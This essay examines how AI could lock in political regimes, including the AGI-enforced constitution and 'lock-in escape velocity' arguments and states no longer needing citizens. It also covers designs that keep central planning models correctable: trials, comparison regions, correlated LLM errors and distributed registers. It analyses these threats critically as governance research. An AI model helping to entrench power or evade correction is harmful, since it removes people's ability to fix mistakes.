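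Soviet central planning lasted 63 years, from the first five-year plan in 1928 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991. That would be an ordinary lifespan for a system with a 1 percent chance of ending each year, but one case is weak evidence for that figure, because 63 years is also consistent with a wide range of others.

### An argument for lock-in without end

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how the chance of escape could stay near zero. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do almost any mental work a person can. The research organisation Forethought dates the paper to October 2022. The philosopher William MacAskill restates their argument and adds to it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

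A country or alliance that dominated the world could try to make its constitution last by training an AGI to enforce it and putting the AGI in charge of robot police and soldiers. It could store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single fire or bomb could destroy them all. The working copies might drift from their purpose as they learned, so the regime would regularly start up an original copy to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

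Each premise of the argument rules out something that has ended regimes. Digital storage preserves the founders' values exactly, so they don't change when the founders die and successors reinterpret what they wrote. Loyal AI enforcers never join a coup or refuse to fire on a crowd. A regime with no outside rivals can't be invaded. This condition would hold under a single world power, or in a world where defence is so much easier than attack that every state keeps what it has.

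The premise about loyalty is the least secure. It requires people to build a machine at least as capable as themselves that reliably keeps the goal they gave it. MacAskill also imagines two countries binding each other with an AI-enforced treaty, relying on future advances in reading an AI's goals from its neural network. Stored copies protect against damage and drift, but not against a mistake in the original. If the first AGI misunderstood the constitution, every later check would confirm the misunderstanding.

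Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "lock-in" for any event that sharply reduces uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run. MacAskill likes this definition because it covers a dictator who could step down any day but never will. A definition based on how hard it is to leave an arrangement also covers this case if we apply it to the dictator's subjects, who can't remove him.

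MacAskill lists other developments that would make escape less likely. Rulers who stopped ageing would never have to hand over power to a new generation, and a state that could choose the next generation's values would have less to fear from it. If people discovered nearly everything there is to discover, new inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power.

A regime would not need all these powers at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government secures itself for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. To last forever, the regime must also reduce its risk of losing power from one stage to the next. If the risk is 10 percent in every stage, the regime will probably be gone by the end of the seventh, after 1,270 years, and it is certain to lose power eventually. If the risk halves each time, from 10 to 5 to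 2.5 percent and so on, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of never losing power. More generally, if the risks in successive stages are independent, a regime has a chance of lasting forever only if those risks add up to a finite total.

The historical examples in the Forethought essay show that rulers often try to entrench themselves, but not that they succeed for long. Mary I of England burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years. It seems to be easier to destroy an alternative permanently than to keep a regime in power. The most durable result on the list is the loss of Catharism, a Christian sect in southern France that a crusade beginning in 1209 helped to wipe out by 1350. The sect never recovered, but Catholic uniformity didn't last, and by the 1560s the region was a stronghold of French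 Protestants.

MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux so far, but he compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. He adds that earlier rulers lacked the technology to make their plans last. He isn't confident that the events needed for lock-in will happen. He estimates, by judgement rather than calculation, that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how good the future could be.

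### States that no longer need their people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how lasting lock-in could arise without a dominant power or a plan. They argue that states serve their people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and one that orders a massacre has to find people willing to carry it out. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and staffed the police and the army, a government could neglect its citizens with little harm to itself. Elections might continue, but officials would have less to lose by ignoring the results.

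The main historical parallel is the rentier state, which gets its money from sources such as oil and therefore depends less on taxpayers. But oil production still needs workers, and in late 1978, strikes in Iran's oil fields cut off much of the Shah's revenue. He fled the country in January 1979. A government funded by the output of machines would be much safer from strikes, so its yearly chance of losing power would fall even if nobody intended it.

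Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one part of society could rescue another. If AI took most jobs, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people who used to fund the government would now rely on it for their rent, giving it power over them. Companies that profit from AI could also use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

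The paper calls the resulting loss of influence "effectively irreversible". The incentives it describes explain why people's influence would weaken, but they don't show that people could never regain it. Jedlička finds it implausible that people would resist so little. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win limits on AI. He adds that many of the workers displaced by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide outcome less likely.

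But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why states listen to their people, the timing of resistance matters a lot. A strike by tax officials could stop a government that still employs them, but not one that has already replaced them.

### How far a planning model would get

The forces that could end a lock-in include rival states, shocks, changing values, internal conflict and poor performance. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of ending it in any year, the lock-in has about a 4.9 percent chance of ending each year and a half-life of about 14 years. Eliminating four of the five would raise the half-life to only about 69 years. A lock-in that lasts thousands of years therefore has to suppress all of them.

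| What could end the lock-in | Effect of a central planning model | What would almost remove the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Rival states | Little; neighbours can still invade or do visibly better | One world power, or an overwhelming advantage for defence |
| Shocks | Better handling of familiar ones, perhaps worse handling of new ones | Forecasts that cover almost any disaster, and nothing left to invent |
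| Changing values | Slower change, if everyone takes the same advice | Rulers who don't die, or a new generation with chosen values |
| Internal conflict | Pooled records help the police to find opponents | AI police and soldiers that never disobey |
| Poor performance | Harder to notice, because untried options leave no records | Near-perfect planning, or nothing left to compare it with |

These forces also work together. East Germany's planners could hide shortages in their statistics, but most East Germans could see on West German television what was in the shops there. A country would likewise have trouble hiding its central model's poor performance for as long as its neighbours used something else and its people could see the neighbours' results.

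A planning model of the kind governments have proposed would meet only one of the three premises in *AGI and Lock-in*, the one about storage. Its goal function is a digital file that a ministry can copy without error. But the file can't stop an official with the right password from changing the goal in an afternoon. Meeting the premise about loyal enforcement would require machines that can use force against people and never turn on those who control them. The Emirati plan to hand half of government operations to AI agents is a small step in that direction, but issuing trade licences is far from commanding an army. Meeting the premise about rivals would require either world domination or borders that no army could cross.

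A planning model could still matter as an early stage of a longer lock-in. A pooled database could help a government secure its power for ten years, which it could use to prepare to hold power for the next twenty. MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to bring new dangers, such as biological weapons that many people could make, and these would give rulers a publicly defensible reason for widespread surveillance.

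### Helbing and the long-term view

Helbing's critique of central control implies that a regime built on such a model would not last. If a society becomes more complex faster than any controller can keep track of it, the controller makes more and more mistakes, which eventually bring down the regime. MacAskill expects better AI to make rulers' mistakes rarer. The two disagree about whether prediction will improve faster than society grows more complex. Evidence that AI systems had become much better at forecasting political crises five years ahead, for example, would support MacAskill's view.

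Helbing's argument shows at most that the regime would perform badly, and some regimes perform badly for a very long time. In the 1990s hundreds of thousands of North Koreans died in a famine, and the same family still rules the country. Poor results end a regime only if they lead someone to overthrow it, vote it out or persuade it to change. However, the view that the lock-in could last a long time depends on powers that no government has yet.

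The two views also emphasise different things. Suppose nine out of ten such regimes have a 5 percent chance of ending each year, and the tenth has a chance of 0.1 percent. Half of them are gone after about 16 years, so someone who predicts an early collapse will usually be right. But the average lifetime is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 118 years,

and the durable regimes contribute 100 of those years. MacAskill can therefore agree that most attempts at lock-in would fail and still consider the danger serious, because the rare success would affect so many generations.

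### Persistence that people want

People sometimes have good reasons to make things hard to change. Constitutions protect free speech and fair trials from whoever holds a majority, and Germany's forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity. MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have made some of their liberal values last for an extremely long time. Those values have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries, and AI-enforced institutions might one day preserve them for much longer.

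People usually want to protect the values they share, so a value's popularity among its supporters isn't evidence that it deserves to last. MacAskill points out that a liberal who fears a fascist takeover has a reason to entrench liberalism, and a fascist who fears liberal democracy has the same reason to entrench fascism. A better test is whether a rule leaves people able to discover and correct mistakes or, in Chin and colleagues' terms, to re-set their goals. The right to criticise the government passes this test because it helps people to change other laws. A central model's index of quality of life would fail if nobody were allowed to question it, even if the index were good today.

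The US Constitution has contained rules of both kinds. It has protected free speech since 1791. It also prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and ruled out any amendment to that clause until then. An amendment could have ended slavery itself at any time, but this required the consent of three-quarters of the states, and there were enough slave states to block it. The states ratified the amendment that abolished slavery only in 1865, after a civil war.

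## How can a model be designed to find out when it is wrong?

The right to criticise a central model does little good if nobody can tell how well it is working. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, in which sensing can fail because the signals are biased, too coarse or too late. A central model makes this problem worse because it helps produce the records that people would use to judge it. Much of the evidence about its mistakes therefore has to come from cases it did not decide.

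### What a trial costs

Suppose an employment office uses policy A, which gets 50 percent of jobseekers into work. A new policy, B, would get 60 percent into work, but the office doesn't know this. It tries B on ten people and drops it if four or fewer find work. The office therefore has about a 17 percent chance of dropping the better policy. If it does, it never tries B again, so it collects no new records that could reveal the mistake.

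The opposite mistake, adopting B when it is worse than A, corrects itself, as the bank's mistake with taxi drivers did. If B's true success rate is 40 percent, it still passes the ten-person trial about 37 percent of the time, but the office then sees poor results and soon returns to A.

A safer plan is to give B to a random 5 percent of the next 10,000 jobseekers. If B's true rate is 40 percent, about 200 of those 500 people will find work instead of 250. If the true rate is 60 percent, the office can learn this from the test and switch to B, which would get about 1,000 more people into work for every 10,000 cases. The chance that B would then get half or fewer of the 500 people into work, and so look no better than the current policy, is only a few in a million. If 40 and 60 percent are the only possibilities and the office expects another 10,000 cases after the test, the test is worthwhile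 as long as B has more than about a 4.5 percent chance of being the better policy.

A greedy rule always picks whatever looks best so far. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when such a rule gets stuck on a worse option. In the simplest case, it tries two options once each, and the better one happens to fail while the other succeeds. The rule never returns to the better option, because that option's average stays at zero and the other's average can't fall that low.

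More generally, a greedy rule can permanently keep choosing an inferior option if that option's results are consistent with its being the best one available. If the office knows nothing about B, A's 50 percent success rate gives it no reason to try B. But if it knows that one of the two policies succeeds 60 percent of the time, it can tell from A's record alone that B is better. Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy rule has some chance, possibly very small, of failing forever in the first situation, but does well in the second.

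A model can sometimes keep learning without deliberate trials. If jobseekers differ enough, it may recommend A to some and B to others, and so keep learning about both. The same paper proves that greedy rules can succeed this way when a simple formula links people's characteristics to their results, and it notes that large experiments have had mixed results. A ministry that funds one policy for everyone doesn't get this benefit, even though a country's population is varied.

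A trial also detects only what happens while someone is still measuring. If B gets people into work faster, it will look better in a one-year test even if the jobs disappear within five years.

### Places without the model

A trial of A against B compares two policies, but it doesn't reveal how the model's own predictions affect people. The two kinds of hospital model that Fybish and Susnjak describe show how to find out. If a model predicts that 30 percent of a group of patients will return to hospital within a month, and only 20 percent return after staff follow up with them, then either the model was wrong or the follow-up worked.

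The hospital can find out which by calculating every patient's score but hiding it from staff for a random tenth of patients. If 30 percent of these patients return, the prediction was right and the follow-up prevents a third of returns. If only 20 percent do, the model overestimates the risk and the follow-up achieves nothing.

The same comparison could reveal that a model is causing some of the deaths it predicts. Suppose it gives a group of patients an 80 percent risk of death. If 80 percent die when doctors see the score but only 60 percent die when they don't, showing doctors the score is causing the extra deaths.

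Hiding individual scores isn't enough when a model affects a whole labour market, so a country might have to keep entire regions outside the model's influence. Hardt's method of estimating feedback from successive retrainings needs no such regions, but it works only while conditions stay the same. Comparing regions with and without the model still works during a recession, provided the recession affects both groups similarly. The comparison needs many regions without the model, ideally chosen at random. If there were only one and its largest factory closed, the country might mistake the effect of the closure for an effect of the model.

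Comparison regions become less useful if people there copy the regions that follow the model. Suppose the model's advice raises graduate employment by 10 percentage points in colleges that follow it, and 40 percent of colleges in the comparison regions follow it too. The measured difference shrinks to 6 points. If all of them follow it, the measured difference is zero, even if the advice does great harm. Copying can also be accidental. For example, officials in a comparison region might ask a chatbot for help without realising that it learned from the central model's decisions.

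Competition between people can also distort the comparison. In a study published in 2013, the economists Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues dealt with this problem when they tested intensive help for young graduates in France who were struggling to find work. They ran the test in 235 local areas across ten regions. They randomly chose whether to offer the programme to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible jobseekers in each area, and a lottery decided who got the offer.

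After eight months, graduates who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those in the same areas who hadn't. But some of this gain came from jobs the others would otherwise have got, especially where jobs were scarce, and it faded over time. If the study hadn't included areas where nobody got help, the researchers would have credited the programme with jobs that it had only moved from one graduate to another. A central model that sent some students to better courses could also look successful because it had moved jobs from other students to them.

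### Consent, fairness and decisions that nobody should randomise

Trials can be unfair because, as Slivkins and colleagues note, participants bear the risk while most of the benefit goes to others later. The risk may also fall unevenly, because an algorithm that explores efficiently runs more tests where it is most uncertain, often on groups with few records, such as recent immigrants.

A lottery is easiest to justify when a programme can't serve everyone. In 2008 Oregon had money to provide public health insurance to about 10,000 more low-income adults, and about 90,000 people signed up for a lottery. Coverage increased visits to emergency departments by about 40 percent, although many people had expected it to reduce them because the insured could see a doctor earlier. A government that introduces a programme to every town in stages can also draw lots to decide which towns go first.

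Random assignment can also be fair when experts don't know which option is better, but it becomes indefensible once they do. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them their diagnosis. It withheld treatment even after penicillin had become standard in the 1940s.

Medical trials now normally require each participant's informed consent. This is impractical for some policies, such as the timing of traffic lights, where a government can instead offer public notice, independent review and a right to complain. These substitutes are less adequate the more a trial could harm someone. Consent also matters more with a central model, because people who dislike its experiments have no competitor to switch to. Allowing people to refuse can bias the results, since those who accept may differ from those who don't.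 The results then need careful interpretation, but this doesn't justify removing the choice.

Some decisions should never depend on chance, including whether a court convicts a defendant, whether a family keeps its child, and whether someone receives a benefit that the law guarantees. Researchers can sometimes study such decisions without randomising them. For example, if a court assigns cases to judges by rota, researchers can compare defendants who got a strict judge with those who got a lenient one. A central model that gave every judge the same recommendation would remove much of the variation between judges that makes this comparison possible.

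Where a trial is acceptable, an operator can limit the harm by accepting only people who score just below the cutoff. The bank that wrongly expected 80 percent of musicians to repay, and needed 90 percent to break even, could lend to a few of them at a small expected loss and would soon discover its mistake. But this method never reaches people whom the model wrongly scores far below the cutoff.

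### Would several models catch each other's mistakes?

A government could also run several models and follow the majority. If each of five models is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as one model alone.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose something misleads all five models in one case out of ten, and in the remaining cases each model errs independently one time in nine. Each model is still right 80 percent of the time overall, but half its errors are shared.

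| Errors | Majority of five is right | Majority of a very large number is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| Half shared | 89% | 90% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% |

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly proves that, under a standard statistical model of shared errors, adding more models reduces the error rate only to a certain floor.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models were both wrong on one test, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a larger test, in which most questions had ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for random guesses. The researchers also had some models grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. A government that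 had one model audit another would risk missing the errors they share.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

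The number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between their errors).

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes. A tenth model with the same correlation would raise this only to 2.21, and adding more could never raise it above 2.6. By the same measure, panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on three sets of questions, about twice as many as the models. The comparison favours people somewhat, because other people's opinions defined the right answers. But the models did no better on a separate task with fixed answers, where they were worth 2.0 votes.

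*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a field closer to government. It tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, and they averaged about 75 percent. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time. The actual vote scored 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

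When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since a wrong key makes every model that knows the law appear to make the same error. Experts checked the questions, but in most areas of law only one specialist did so.

Models also share errors when they predict events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. But part of any such correlation comes from events that nobody could foresee. Two people who independently give every coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads make identical errors, because their errors depend only on how the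 coin lands.

Spiro also checked whether the models' errors had spread to the website's human forecasters after ChatGPT came out, and found no clear sign that they had, though the test could easily have missed a small effect. The human forecasts were much more accurate than the models', so for now they remain a useful check on the models.

Using different companies' models doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. In Kohli's main test, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. Yet *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks that measured how faithfully models respond, while the other models it tested averaged 0.90 with one another. A government would therefore have to measure shared errors on its own tasks, and do so again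 whenever a supplier changed its model. The models' confidence is a poor substitute for this measurement, since in a small test described in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic were often confident about wrong answers they shared.

### One model with several outlooks

Some researchers want a single model to represent many points of view, an aim they call pluralistic alignment. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three versions in 2024. Suppose someone asks whether the government should close a small rural hospital. The first kind of model sets out the range of reasonable answers. The second can answer from a chosen perspective, such as a local patient's or a taxpayer's. The third gives each answer as often as the population would, so if 70 percent of people oppose the closure, it answers no about 70 percent of the time.

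All three could slow narrowing, because users would see more than one view. The third could also make a model's answers a better guide to public opinion. However, Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that standard methods of training chatbots to be helpful can move their answers further from the population's. Someone also still has to decide which answers are reasonable or which population to copy.

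Having one model present several outlooks also differs from having several independent decision-makers. If the model underestimates how many patients would have to travel to another hospital, the views it generates for a local patient and a taxpayer may both be based on the same wrong number. The government also makes only one decision and observes one result, however many outlooks the model presents. If ten regions decide separately, some may keep their hospitals and others may close them, so people can compare the results. Real patients can also report things that are missing from the model's data and vote against whoever ignored them.

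In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) accept that when one algorithm replaces many others of similar quality, decision-makers explore less and can no longer combine different judgements. But they argue that an ensemble, a single system that combines all those algorithms, could do at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better. For example, it could deliberately try different policies in different regions, instead of relying on local officials to disagree by chance.

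They add that it is unclear whether such an ensemble is practical. It needs different algorithms, and a government that has already replaced its local systems may have none left to combine. If one supplier builds all the algorithms from the same records, they may also share most of their errors.

### Which part of lock-in each design addresses

The table also includes a penalty that weakens feedback during retraining and the adjustment to the data for places that police patrol more heavily.

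| Design | Narrowing | Dependence on the start | Difficulty of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing random trials | Keep a few alternatives in use | Reduce it, if officials act on the results | Show what switching would gain, but don't pay for it |
| Comparison regions | Preserve variety there | Reveal the model's influence | Keep staff who can work without the model |
| Randomised or staged introduction | Delays it | Tests a policy before everyone adopts it | Makes it easier to stop partway |
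| Penalty during retraining | No direct effect | Reduces it, if a stable signal exists | No effect |
| Adjustment for patrols | Keeps less-patrolled districts in view | Reduces the effect of old records | No effect |
| Several models | Helps if their answers differ | Helps if they learned from different records | Provides a replacement, if officials can use it |
| One model with several outlooks | Shows users more views | Little effect | No effect |

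A correction can fail to overcome a structural advantage. Ravazzi and colleagues simulated a platform that shifted promotion away from channels that benefited from how its users influence one another. When one community of users was much larger than the other, even the strongest setting of this correction did not change which of two channels was more likely to win.

Comparison regions help most with the difficulty of abandoning the model, which the other designs mostly do not address. Their officials still draw up budgets, inspect colleges and keep their own records, so they could train others if the country stopped using the model. They must make real decisions to keep these skills. If a region officially works without the model but waits to see the model's recommendations for other regions, its staff lose the same skills as everyone else.

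## How can decisions stay distributed and reversible?

A region can serve as a comparison for the rest of the country only if its officials have a legal right to decide differently and keep that right when they disagree with the national government. Laws and institutions have to protect this right, because no model design can guarantee it. Helbing and his co-authors listed what such institutions should protect, and recent cases in Estonia and the Netherlands show how some of these protections work under pressure.

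### Ten principles and the law

The ten principles in the Scientific American manifesto fall into four groups according to what they protect.

| What they protect | Principles | What a law could require |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions and different ideas | Decentralised information systems, social and economic diversity, collective intelligence | Local control of named systems |
| People's control over their data and what they see | Self-determination and participation, user-controlled filters, digital literacy | A right to a copy of one's data, a choice of filters, school lessons |
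| Information that people can check | Transparency, less distortion and pollution of information | Publication of models, data sources and error rates |
| Cooperation without a centre | Interoperability, digital assistants and coordination tools | Common formats for exchanging data |

A principle is specific enough to enact if a judge could tell when someone had broken it. The right to a copy meets this test, but "support diversity" doesn't. The manifesto would require anyone who holds data about a person to send it automatically, in a standard format, to a store that the person controls. EU law has contained a weaker version since 2018, under which people have to ask for their data. The EU right to move data elsewhere doesn't cover data that a public body processes for its official tasks, so although it helps customers leave a bank, it wouldn't help anyone leave a central model.

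One of the co-authors, the economist Bruno Frey, made two further proposals that a parliament could enact now. The first would require every official body to appoint a devil's advocate, who develops objections and alternatives to each proposal. The advocate would add little if the objections came from the same model that wrote the proposal. Frey's second proposal would let officials choose by lot among the options they consider reasonable, which is a form of exploration.

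### Estonia's separate registers

In September 1996, Estonian television showed an illegal database in which a hacker had combined home addresses, debts and other private records. Estonia has tried to avoid central databases ever since, according to *Introduction of X-tee* (Veldre, 2016). It instead built a data exchange system called X-tee, known internationally as X-Road.

Veldre explains X-Road with the example of a town looking for the owner of a stray pet that carries a microchip. The town needs one fact from the Pet Register and another from the Population Register. It must first join X-Road and make a separate agreement with each register. To use the Population Register, it must also show that it needs personal data for a public task. The town's computer then sends each register a request and gets the answer directly, in encrypted form. The office that runs X-Road admits members and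 keeps a list of services, but the answers don't pass through it. The system accepts only predefined types of request, so a user can't, for example, ask for all the black cats in a street. It also logs who asked what, for which institution and when.

This arrangement can be fast. The European Commission reports that a police check on a car used to take three officers 20 minutes and now takes one officer two seconds. e-Estonia's *X-road*, an official promotional page, claims that the system saves 1,345 years of working time each year, but doesn't explain the calculation. Both figures compare X-Road with the slower methods it replaced, so they don't show whether a central database would be faster.

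Separate custody limits what a thief can take from any one register. It also lets someone refuse a request for data, as a dispute over bank statements in Estonia shows. The country's Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering, used to get statements through a state channel called the enforcement register. The justice minister suspended its access in the summer of 2025, according to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026). An inspection for the Chancellor of Justice, who checks that the state respects the constitution, had found no adequate legal basis for that access.

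The unit kept asking banks directly for statements. One bank, LHV, refused and won four joined cases in an administrative court, according to ERR News' *Court*. The unit planned to appeal, and LHV believed that the other banks were still handing over statements. If the statements had already been in a government pool, no bank could have refused to provide them.

Suspending one agency's access also left the rest of the system running, but it slowed investigations. The head of that agency, the Financial Intelligence Unit, described a fraud in which the money left the country one day and had reached accounts at 14 institutions by the next, according to ERR News' *Financial Intelligence Unit awaits restoration of powers by Riigikogu*. In October 2026 parliament voted to restore access under tighter rules. The unit may request a statement only for a specific case and only if it can't get the information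 another way, according to ERR's *Riigikogu kiitis heaks muudatused, millega RAB peaks tagasi saama kaotatud õigused*. The law then went to the new president, Ülle Madise, for signature. She had raised the original objection as Chancellor of Justice.

### What separate registers don't prevent

An agency with permission to query a register can query it very often. Linntam writes in *Health data and a blindfold game with citizens* that Estonia's Internal Security Service made about 13,000 queries of health data in 13 months. About 2,600 of them were for intelligence or criminal cases, without the knowledge or consent of the people whose data was queried. He doubts that all of these were lawful.

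A government can also pool data later. One Estonian bill would have let the Financial Intelligence Unit combine data from 11 national registers, according to Ground News' *Ligi*, but the president at the time declined to sign it. The finance ministry still wants a version of this database. It argues that an agency confined to its own records can't see complex criminal patterns, according to ERR News' *Ministry concerned over declining political will to fight money laundering in Estonia*. The ministry has since removed private individuals' bank accounts from the plan.

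Oversight can also miss what agencies do when they combine registers. In an October 2026 report for the think tank Põhimõtte Koda, the lawyers Paul Keres and Andri Rohtla found that Estonia's rules and oversight mostly apply to single registers, and that nobody is clearly responsible for what agencies do with several registers combined. They also concluded that Estonia is not a total surveillance society.

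X-Road also lacks independent accounts of the same facts, because each fact is supposed to have one original register that all the others consult. This prevents contradictions, but if that register wrongly lists a woman as living abroad, the tax office, the hospital and the school all receive the same error. If someone notices the mistake, one correction reaches them all.

Most importantly for lock-in, every agency could keep its own records and still buy the same model. X-Road might make this easier, since a single AI agent with the right permissions could query many registers. Estonia's justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, has said Estonia can't build its state around AI that a foreign supplier could withdraw or suddenly make a hundred times more expensive, according to ERR News' *Justice minister*. The open-source options she wants would protect Estonia against both risks, but agencies that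 ran the same open model would still share its errors.

### When local decisions produce learning

Keeping decisions distributed requires dividing authority as well as keeping records separate. Under the principle of subsidiarity, a higher level of government acts only where a lower one can't do the job adequately. Frey wants regions and towns to set many of their own taxes and budgets. He also proposes overlapping authorities that each handle one task, so a village could join one for its schools and another for its water.

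The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which several decision-making bodies are formally independent but take account of one another. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared neighbourhoods with small police departments to similar ones patrolled by a big city force. Across many studies, they found no large, centralised department that did better than the small ones on multiple measures. But some tasks, such as running a crime laboratory, worked better at a larger scale. Her results support a mixture in which, for example, a town runs its own patrols but shares a laboratory with many other towns.

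Regions' results can differ by luck, so comparing them doesn't necessarily show which policies work better. Suppose ten regions run job programmes that each get 50 percent of people into work on average, but chance typically moves a region's result by 5 percentage points. The highest reported result will average almost 58 percent, but a government that copied that region's programme would gain nothing.

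The United States avoided this problem when it let states change their welfare rules in the 1980s and 1990s. Federal officials usually required states to evaluate the changes rigorously, often with random assignment, so other states could learn which ones had worked. The political scientist Craig Volden later found that, in children's health insurance, states tended to copy the policies of states that had succeeded in covering more poor children.

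Pilots in China show how such learning can go wrong. The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied more than 600 policy experiments that the central government had started since 1980. Most took place in unusually prosperous areas, and local officials put in extra effort that other places couldn't match. The central government didn't fully account for these advantages when it judged the results, so it tended to overestimate how well a policy would work nationally.

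Regions need the freedom to differ, and a body with no stake in the results needs to choose the test sites and measure outcomes the same way everywhere. A central office is well suited to that job. The regions must also differ in practice, and they may stop doing so if their officials all consult the same chatbot.

Local authority leaves some people worse off because of where they live. In 2025 an adult with no income and no children could get public health insurance through Medicaid in New York but generally not in Texas, which had declined to expand the programme. Researchers learned a lot from such differences between states, but that didn't help Texans who were left uninsured.

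### Participation, with and without an AI mediator

People can also take part in decisions directly. Since 2015 a Taiwanese project called vTaiwan has used Polis, a program for large online discussions. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's, but they can't reply. Polis groups people who vote alike and then looks for statements that all the groups support.

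Suppose one group has 1,000 members and another has 500. Statement A wins 90 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, while statement B wins 65 percent of both. A has more support overall, with 67 percent against 65. Polis can instead multiply the two groups' rates:

A: 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18

B: 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42

B now comes first because it appeals to both sides.

In vTaiwan's best-known case, drivers, passengers and others debated how to regulate Uber. The groups agreed on points such as insurance, and the government later adopted rules that reflected much of what they had agreed on. MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that vTaiwan had discussed 26 issues and that more than 80 percent had led to some government action. This figure doesn't show how often the government would have acted anyway, and ministers were free to ignore the results.

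AI has a larger role in the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. People in small groups write down their opinions on a question. A language model drafts several statements for the group, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system presents the likely winner. The members criticise it, and the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in total, participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56 percent of the time. Groups were also less divided afterwards. But the human mediators were other participants, not professionals, and closer agreement doesn't make a decision better.

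Using the same AI mediator everywhere could recentralize decisions that participation was supposed to keep distributed. Suppose 1,000 towns each discuss whether to close small schools. If human mediators shift the outcome by a typical 5 percentage points, each in a random direction, most of the shifts cancel and the national average is off by only about 0.16 points. If one AI mediates every discussion and shifts each outcome by 1 point in the same direction, the bias in each town is smaller, but the national average is off by a full point because the shifts don't cancel.

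The danger is smaller if participants keep the final vote, can propose their own statements, and can read the original opinions beside the AI's summary. Towns could also choose different mediators, though today's models make correlated errors, which limits how much this would help.

### How long the Dutch correction took

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how slowly a state with courts, elections and a free press can correct a mistake. The tax office paid parents a benefit in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to it. Officials and courts read the law so strictly that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid a small part of her own share had to repay the whole benefit. For example, a missing receipt for 200 euros could lead to a demand for 10,000.

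From 2013 the office also used a self-learning model to select claims for checking. Until 2018 one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to an Amnesty International investigation, the officials who checked a flagged claim got no explanation of its score.

| Date | What happened | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The office stops payments to about 300 families who used one childminding agency | Many parents can't find out which proof they lack |
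| March 2017 | One of the office's own lawyers advises it to compensate them | Managers don't follow the advice |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman calls for compensation | He can't compel the office to pay |
| October 2019 | The highest administrative court abandons the all-or-nothing reading | It had upheld that reading for years |
| December 2020 | A parliamentary inquiry finds an "unprecedented injustice" | Parliament had passed the strict laws |
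| January 2021 | The government resigns | Many families are still waiting for compensation |

The court changed its mind more than five years after the first families' losses. By 2025 the state had recognised around 40,000 parents as victims. Most of the pressure that finally forced the correction came from outside the tax office, from a lawyer for the parents, two persistent members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws.

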